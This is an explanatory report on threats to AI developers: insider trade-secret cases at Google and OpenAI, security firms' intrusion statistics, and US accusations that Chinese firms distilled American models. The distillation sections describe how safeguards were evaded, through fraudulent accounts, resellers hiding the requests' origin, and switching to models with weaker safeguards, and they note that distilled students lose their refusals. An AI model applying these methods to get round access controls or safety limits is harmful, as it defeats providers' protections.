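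A young company in China called Rongshu offered Ding the post of chief technology officer, and in 2023 he founded his own firm there, Zhisuan. A Zhisuan document contained a description of Google's computing platform and the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". While Ding was in China promoting the firm, an intern allegedly used Ding's badge at Google to make him appear to be in the office, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*.

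Prosecutors also tried to show that he meant to help the Chinese state. Their evidence included his application to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai, in which he wrote that he would help China build computing infrastructure "on par with the international level". In January 2026 a jury convicted him on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The FBI called it the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage (The Indian Express' *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026)).

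That distinction lasted until August, when Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the seven espionage counts and kept the other seven, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Economic espionage requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. The judge found too little evidence that Ding had such intent or knowledge between May 2022 and April 2023. The prosecutors' case was weaker because Ding applied to the talent programme in late 2023, months after most of the copying.

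On 1 September the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release, a $25,000 fine and more than $189,000 in restitution. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the US government imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess (2026), *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). Officials can impose sanctions without proving a case to a jury, so the sanctions do not fill the gap that the judge identified. The surviving verdict establishes that an insider took AI secrets and had commercial ambitions in China, but not that the Chinese state asked for the secrets.

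### A recorder behind the television

On 30 September 2026, a team searching a conference room at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters found a recording device plugged into the back of a television. The FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi citizen who had worked on the company's product team since July 2025. OpenAI fired him the same day.

OpenAI described the device as sophisticated, with advanced encryption and a way to transfer data discreetly (Daily Pakistan's *Saudi Engineer faces up to 5 Years in Jail* (2026)). But its core was a thumb-sized hobbyist circuit board wrapped in toilet paper. A professional spy service might choose cheap parts because they are hard to trace, so the parts do not reveal who was behind the device.

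Prosecutors say they found more than 160 hours of audio on Alfozan's laptop, including at least one meeting between OpenAI and representatives of a foreign government. They also say he photographed a confidential document about a deal with another company. He allegedly asked Codex, an OpenAI work tool, about the company's meetings with the Saudi communications ministry and with Humain, an AI company backed by the Saudi sovereign wealth fund. He was in contact with the communications minister, according to Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*.

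A member of the Saudi royal family had tried several times to recruit the Saudi engineer in the OpenAI case to work on an AI project in the kingdom. After the engineer's arrest, his wife and child left the United States on tickets that a Saudi military official had bought, prosecutors say (The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*).

None of this proves that he was working for Saudi Arabia. The charge is unlawful recording, not espionage or theft of trade secrets, and prosecutors left open whether he wanted to help a foreign government, advance his own business or both. He might also have been in contact with officials because he was looking for a senior engineering job at home. His lawyers called him an overly curious tinkerer and said the government had shown no evidence that he acted for Saudi intelligence.

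Alfozan pleaded not guilty, and in late November a judge released him on a $1 million bond before a trial expected in January (The National, *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond*, 2026). Prosecutors have since asked the court to return him to custody because of his ties to Saudi Arabia (KQED, *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*, 2026).

OpenAI said in October that it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. Recordings of meetings could still reveal research methods, planned products or the terms of a negotiation. If prosecutors prove a link to the Saudi government, this would be the closest public case to a state stealing from a frontier developer. Saudi Arabia is an American partner and is not among the states usually suspected of such theft.

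Saudi Arabia has recruited an employee of an American technology company before. In 2022 a jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, of spying for the kingdom. Prosecutors said at his trial that he had passed on private information about users linked to the kingdom's critics in exchange for hundreds of thousands of dollars. He received 42 months in prison, according to Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*.

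### CrowdStrike's count and Google's statement

In June 2026, CrowdStrike (2026) accused China of stealing "AI Capabilities It Can’t Build" in the headline of its announcement of a study of attacks on technology companies. The study covers April 2025 to March 2026 and attributes more than 58% of state-sponsored targeted intrusions against the sector to China-linked groups.

The sector is far broader than AI laboratories. According to TechInformed, it includes makers of computer hardware and semiconductors, software companies and IT consultants. In its announcement, CrowdStrike names no company that the Chinese groups entered, and the percentage does not show whether they attacked any AI developers. CrowdStrike also sells protection against such intrusions, so it benefits when companies worry about them.

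One Chinese group, Murky Panda, tried common passwords on large numbers of accounts, a method called password spraying. According to the announcement, the attack affected more than 340 American entities. CrowdStrike's longer summary describes the targets as "primarily" American and spread across several sectors, with technology among the most affected. The figure therefore includes organisations outside the technology industry, and password spraying does not always succeed.

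The summary's claim about motive is also weaker than the headline's. It describes AI capabilities as "likely a high-value target", an inference from China's goal of technological self-sufficiency. Some of the groups had other aims. Sunrise Panda targeted email systems in East and Southeast Asia that might carry government messages, and others sought access to technology companies' customers. Warp Panda is closer to what an AI developer would fear because it repeatedly broke into North American technology organisations and stayed there, but CrowdStrike does not report that the group took any AI model.

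North Korea's Famous Chollima group uses AI and American front companies to place workers in remote technology jobs under false names. It was behind 47% of state-sponsored intrusions in which a person typed commands inside the victim's network. China's 58% counts a different kind of intrusion, so the two figures add up to more than 100%. CrowdStrike thinks the North Koreans mainly want money, but a worker placed to earn a salary could still copy files or give access to a colleague with different orders.

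Anthropic told investors in a filing before its stock market listing in November 2026 that it had been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expected more such attempts (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). Anthropic also warned in the filing that state-backed groups and competitors could pressure employees after they join. It did not name a country in the quoted passage or say what the applicants wanted.

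Google's account is more reassuring. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote that "we have not observed direct attacks on frontier models or generative AI products" from APT groups. The report later limits this statement to 2025 and to groups Google tracks. Google had seen companies and researchers try to copy Gemini using its answers, which is different from a direct attack.

Google did not define "direct attacks". In May it wrote that frontier models remained "highly resilient to direct compromise" and that attackers had not found a way past the models' "core security logic". This suggests that Google meant attacks on the models themselves, such as attempts to defeat their built-in protections. A hacker who used an employee's password to copy weights from a storage server might not count. Google also knows much more about its own networks and those of Mandiant's clients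 than about its competitors' networks, and it would have commercial reasons not to disclose a theft of its own models.

CrowdStrike's and Google's findings are consistent, because Chinese groups can attack hundreds of technology companies in a year without Google seeing any of the groups it tracks attack a frontier model.

China denies in general terms that it hacks for the state, as its embassy in Washington did again in December 2026. When the United States accused Chinese hackers of reading officials' email through Microsoft in 2023, Chinese diplomats called the accusation disinformation and said the United States was the worse offender. CrowdStrike did not name the victims behind its figures, so China has little to rebut in detail.

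### How the companies behave

AI companies act as though spies are targeting them. OpenAI has hired from the CIA and made an FBI veteran its head of corporate security. Constantin reports that Meta keeps its most advanced AI laboratory in a building that other employees cannot enter, and that Anthropic has recruited former intelligence staff to watch for threats among its employees.

OpenAI's training sessions include a scenario in which a parent at a playground befriends an employee and turns out to be a spy. The company also tells staff to wipe whiteboards in case cleaners are working for someone else, and warns them about agents who offer sex or romance. Google and Anthropic have given similar warnings, according to Mint.

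These precautions are weak evidence that states have already tried to steal from the companies, because a company with valuable secrets would also take such precautions after reading about attempts elsewhere. They do show that the companies' security staff consider the threat serious enough to justify the expense and the inconvenience to researchers.

### What silence proves

The lack of a confirmed theft is evidence that none has happened only to the extent that the public would have heard about one. Suppose someone starts with a 10% estimate that a state has stolen a frontier model's weights, and thinks such a theft would have a 20% chance of being public by now. Out of 1,000 hypothetical cases, 100 include a theft, which becomes public in 20 and stays secret in 80. The other 900 have no theft. If no theft has been made public, 980 cases remain possible, and 80 of them include a theft.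 The estimate therefore falls from 10% to about 8%.

If a theft had an 80% chance of becoming public, only 20 of the 100 thefts would remain secret, and the estimate would fall to 20 out of 920, or about 2%. In general, if the starting estimate is *p* and a theft has a chance *d* of becoming public, the new estimate is *p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*).

| Estimate before considering the silence | If a theft had a 20% chance of being public | 50% chance | 80% chance |
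|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 5% | 2% |
| 30% | 26% | 18% | 8% |
| 50% | 44% | 33% | 17% |

All these numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured the starting estimate or the chance of disclosure, and two reasonable people could start from different rows and reach very different estimates.

The public usually learns of a theft only if someone detects it and someone then discloses it. If each step had a 90% chance, the public would learn of about 80% of thefts. If detection had a 50% chance and disclosure a 40% chance, the public would learn of 20%.

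The known cases make the lower figure more plausible. Google took 19 months to find Ding's first uploads, and OpenAI's 2023 intrusion stayed out of the news for more than a year after the company learned of it. However, these cases are not enough to estimate a rate, because they include only incidents that became public. Copying terabytes of weights should also be easier to notice than copying documents.

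An intelligence agency might learn of a theft before the victim does by spying on the thief. Publishing the discovery could expose the agency's source, so the agency might only warn the company privately. Experts quoted by ProtoThema want AI companies to work more closely with the US government, partly because the government has classified information about what foreign states can do.

Other pressures make disclosure more likely. AI researchers often change employers, and reporters follow the companies closely. Since late 2023, US rules have required listed companies to disclose a serious hacking incident within four working days of deciding that it matters to investors, although the attorney general can allow a delay for national security. The rule did not apply to Anthropic before its listing, and a company cannot report a theft it has not noticed.

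The lack of public cases is also better evidence that criminals have not stolen a frontier model than that states have not. The people who leaked the Llama and Mistral models published the files, and the Discord group showed its access to a reporter. A criminal gang that sold the weights or demanded a ransom would risk exposing the theft, while a state that wanted to use a model in secret would have strong reason to avoid attention.

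After Alfozan's arrest, Randy Watt, whose firm assesses threats for companies, told The Wall Street Journal that "catching one guy means there are half a dozen out there". He gave no data for that ratio. One arrest may be a reason to raise estimates of how many insiders are recording meetings or copying files, but it doesn't show how many others there are or whether any of them works for a state.

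Failed attempts are even less likely than successful thefts to become public. A company that blocks an intruder early has little reason to announce it, and may never learn whether the intruder wanted model weights, email or a way into a customer's network. The absence of public reports is therefore very weak evidence that no state has tried to steal a frontier model.

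## Copying a model through its answers: the distillation campaigns

American companies and agencies have accused Chinese AI firms of copying American models' abilities on a huge scale through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Distillation requires no break-in, because the provider's service sends out the answers. The accused are companies rather than state hacking groups, so their campaigns are relevant to state theft mainly if the Chinese government directs the campaigns or its security services benefit from them.

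### From answers to a second model

Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body, calls the larger model the "teacher" and the smaller one the "student". Engineers send questions to the teacher, save its answers, discard the poor ones and train the student on the rest.

The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* describes a small example. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and had another OpenAI model translate them. They trained Qwen2.5-72B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on a set of 10,750 examples they had assembled in two languages.

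A language model writes one token at a time, after giving each possible next token a probability. During distillation, the training software measures how improbable the student finds the tokens that the teacher wrote. For a question *x* and an answer made up of tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, it adjusts the student's weights to reduce this sum:

L = −[log p(*y*₁ | *x*) + log p(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) + … + log p(*y*ₙ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ₋₁)]

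Here p is the probability the student assigns to the teacher's next token. A token assigned a 10% chance adds 2.3 to the sum. If training raises that chance to 50%, the token adds only 0.7. After training on thousands of answers, the student tends to respond as the teacher would, including to similar new questions.

Answers that show step-by-step reasoning are especially valuable because the student model can learn the method as well as the result. The teacher model can also generate practice tasks or grade the student's attempts, and training then reinforces the attempts that scored well.

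The student keeps its own weights, which may differ from the teacher's in number and arrangement. It learns the skills shown in the teacher's answers, but may remain weak at anything the engineers did not ask the teacher about. Asia Times reports that even the White House memo accusing Chinese companies said such models "do not replicate the full performance of the original".

Most safeguards don't pass to the student either. The provider's filters aren't copied, just as they wouldn't be if the weights were stolen, and engineers collecting useful answers have little reason to keep refusals. Anthropic says its research found that a distilled model can help with dangerous work in biology or hacking even when the collected answers contain little about those subjects, because better reasoning carries over. The student's developer can add its own restrictions, though they may serve a different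 purpose. Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude write censorship-safe alternatives to politically sensitive questions, probably to teach DeepSeek's models to avoid such topics.

### The accusations of 2026

OpenAI had complained about distillation since early 2025. In February 2026 it told a US House committee that it saw signs of "ongoing attempts by DeepSeek" to distil American models, Defense One (2026) reports.

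On 23 February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million exchanges, Moonshot AI for over 3.4 million, and DeepSeek, the best known of the three, for over 150,000, less than 1% of the total. However, the number of exchanges is a poor measure of the benefit, because a few thousand well-chosen answers can improve a model.

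Anthropic says the companies got around its ban on users in China through resellers that spread requests over many accounts and hid their origin. It identified the companies from internet addresses, technical details of the requests and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. Some details matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. Outsiders cannot check most of this evidence, and Anthropic used it to argue for chip export controls it already supported.

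The White House followed on 23 April with a memo by Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser. He accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns, according to Newsday. The memo named no companies.

In June, Anthropic wrote to two senators about Alibaba. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* reports 28.8 million exchanges and almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. In September, Anthropic accused seven Chinese companies of running further campaigns since its February post and gave new counts for five of them.

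| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | About 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | About 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | About 860,000 |
| Z.AI, also called Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | About 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | About 20,000 |

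The averages for Alibaba and Moonshot are correct only if the counts cover all 92 days. Anthropic gave no new count for SenseTime or MiniMax. It said SenseTime had bought records of other people's conversations with Claude, and that MiniMax had set up a reseller through a shell company to collect such records itself.

The NSA, the FBI and CISA made the most detailed government accusation in a joint advisory on 8 September, which named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. CyberScoop quotes the agencies as calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the agencies said the six companies had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024.

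The agencies linked particular American models to particular Chinese ones. They said, for example, that Moonshot had used answers from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, the strong open-weight model released in July. They also connected DeepSeek's campaign to V3 and R1, which DeepSeek first released in December 2024 and January 2025. But many of the American models they listed as targets, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, came out months later, so DeepSeek could have used them only for later versions of V3 and R1 or for other models.

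Five companies appear on both the agencies' list and Anthropic's. That is some corroboration, but the agencies may have relied partly on information from Anthropic and other American developers.

### What the Chinese government knew

The agencies wrote that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that knowing about the campaigns is different from directing them, and that the word "likely" hedges even the claim of awareness. SecureWorld found no direct evidence of state direction or coordination in the advisory. The link to the state is weak compared with the one in the hacking indictments, which name officers who allegedly gave orders.

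The Chinese government certainly knew about the accusation by July 2026, when US Commerce Department officials raised it with Chinese regulators in Chengdu. The Straits Times, carrying a Reuters investigation, reports that the Chinese side defended distillation as standard practice and was open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no firm commitment. The meeting does not show what Chinese officials knew in late 2024.

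Chinese policy encourages distillation in general. In January 2026, eight government agencies published guidance that supports it as a way to bring cheaper AI into factories. But Reuters reviewed more than 300 papers, patents and other documents and found no government instruction to distil American models. One of its sources said that Chinese developers had recently asked the industry regulator how to distinguish ordinary use of foreign models from organised collection of their answers, which makes it less likely that they were acting on a state order.

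*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, presents distillation as part of a wider effort by the Communist Party and Chinese developers to overcome the shortage of chips, an effort that also includes smuggling chips and using foreign hardware remotely. But the companies would have a commercial reason to copy a competitor's best product even without encouragement from Beijing.

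### How the abilities could reach security services

The simplest way for the Chinese state to get distilled capabilities is to download them. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba publish models as open weights, so anything these models learned from Claude or GPT is available to anyone, including the army and the police. PLA units have asked for DeepSeek by name in their tenders, and the espionage group VAPOR PANDA used mainly DeepSeek to run its attacks. If the American accusations of distillation are right, state hackers have already used a model that learned partly from American ones. Nobody has shown how much that training helped the attacks.

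Z.AI's campaign was more directly related to hacking. Before releasing its GLM 5.3 model, Z.AI's researchers allegedly built hacking exercises from public lists of software flaws and collected solutions from another American company's AI. Such exercises can teach a model to attack networks, but companies also use them to build security products. Anthropic did not report any use by a Chinese agency.

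Military researchers have also distilled American models, as Baptista's review of papers and patents showed. The Jamestown Foundation reviewed dozens of Chinese papers from 2024 to 2026 and concluded that the military and public security services were using models built partly by distillation. These papers are direct evidence of interest and experiments, but they don't establish how well any system worked outside a laboratory.

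Anthropic came across other security users by accident. It says Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude, returned Claude's answers as their own, and saved exchanges for training. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period.

One of Moonshot's customers, probably affiliated with the PLA, had uploaded surveillance records of a single person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu to find out whether the person was behaving abnormally. Engineers building a case management system for a city police force used DeepSeek, as did someone working with data from an agency of Russia's defence ministry. These cases show that security services and their contractors use the accused companies' products, but not what a distilled model can do for them, because Claude produced the answers. Forwarding the requests to Claude also exposed Chinese and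 Russian government data to an American company, probably against both governments' wishes.

### Common practice, broken contract or theft

China's Commerce Ministry calls distillation common practice. Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington, dismissed the September advisory as a deliberate attack on China's AI development, according to The Next Web. None of the six companies answered requests for comment. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) calls distillation a "widely accepted industry technique" that Washington has turned into a security threat.

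The Chinese side has a point that distillation is common. Elon Musk has admitted that his American company xAI used OpenAI's output. CyberScoop notes that American developers also face lawsuits over the material they trained on, and critics accused Anthropic of hypocrisy when it made its first accusations (Fortune, 2026). But the fact that distillation is common does not address the main American complaints, which are about fake accounts, hidden locations and the scale of the collection.

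Distillation itself is not illegal. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' answers to build competing models, and the policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) told a US Senate committee that breaking such terms is a contractual violation. Other legal claims are uncertain. American copyright law protects works by human authors, and most of a model's answers have no human author. Trade secret law protects information that its owner keeps secret, so it is hard to apply to answers sold to any customer, although it might cover reasoning that the provider hides.

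The companies may face more legal risk from how they got access than from the training. Anthropic says that resellers opened accounts with stolen payment cards and used stolen access keys. Both are crimes however the answers are used, but prosecutors would have to show that an AI company that bought the access knew about them.

The US government could impose penalties without settling these questions in court. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which a House committee advanced on 22 April, would create a public list of those responsible and authorise sanctions on them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. On 23 July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions and the Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies on it, would be "on the table" for covert distillation that amounted to theft. Four days later, China Daily published *US warned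 over AI sanctions threat* (2026). By mid-October the government had put no company on the Entity List over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026).

### How much of China's progress it explains

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that Moonshot has denied that distillation produced Kimi K3's gains and credits changes to the model's architecture. All of these sources have an interest in the answer they give. The Institute for Progress estimates that distillation closes about half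 of a 13-month American lead, which puts its view between the two positions.

The stages of training help explain the disagreement. Pretraining gives a model its basic knowledge and uses most of the computing power, while post-training shapes how it handles particular tasks. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Lin that blocking distillation mainly affects post-training. Even Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would total only about 150 billion tokens if each answer averaged 1,000 tokens, while pretraining needs trillions. A Chinese developer therefore still has to build a strong model before training it on American models' answers can help much.

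The agencies also criticized DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training V3 because it leaves out the cost of data obtained through distillation. DeepSeek stated in its technical report that the figure covers the official training run and excludes earlier research and experiments. The agencies are right that it understates the cost of building such a model, but that does not show how much distillation contributed.

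Z.AI missed its planned November 2026 release of GLM-5.5, partly because of better safeguards against distillation, according to a person cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The delay suggests that the company's flagship models depend at least partly on distillation. But in the same month Z.AI released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion weights. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models about three or four times as large. If so, Z.AI can also make progress through design.

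### Whether distillation makes weight theft less likely

For most purposes, distillation leaves less reason to steal weights. It is cheap. At an assumed price of $25 per million tokens, 151 million answers of 1,000 tokens each would cost about $3.8 million, although long questions and answers could make the total many times higher. Private companies do the work and bear most of the blame, and the government can describe the copying as a contract dispute, whereas an intrusion by an intelligence service would be much harder to explain away.

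Distillation also keeps developers dependent on the models they copy. The Shanghai researchers warned that developers who relied on it too heavily would have to wait for others' breakthroughs. And it is hard to use on the unreleased and restricted models that a state would have most reason to steal. Anthropic said it had seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which are not open to the public.

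Countermeasures are also making some of the released models harder to copy. Anthropic now gives users only a summary of Claude's reasoning and can require the owners of suspicious accounts to verify their identity. The three agencies recommend that providers also give suspected distillers worse answers without telling them, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns*. The Next Web objects that a wrongly suspected customer would have no way of knowing their answers had been made worse. According to Anthropic, Z.AI tried to copy hacking skills from Fable but gave up because of Fable's safeguards.

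If such measures worked completely, they would make stolen weights more valuable, because stealing them would erase a larger American lead. The Institute for Progress estimates that the lead would grow from about six or seven months to about 13. Yusuf Mahmood told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese methods of taking American AI tend to escalate and, in the extreme, would involve substantial support from the national security services.

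The companies' known responses have been milder. Z.AI's researchers switched from Fable to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. Moonshot reportedly turned to Google's and Meta's models after OpenAI and Anthropic blocked its access (Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*). A company that loses access to one American model has an easier option than theft as long as it can still easily query another strong one. A spy agency that wants an unreleased model for hacking or codebreaking has no such substitute, so stopping distillation would change its reasons for theft much less than a company's.
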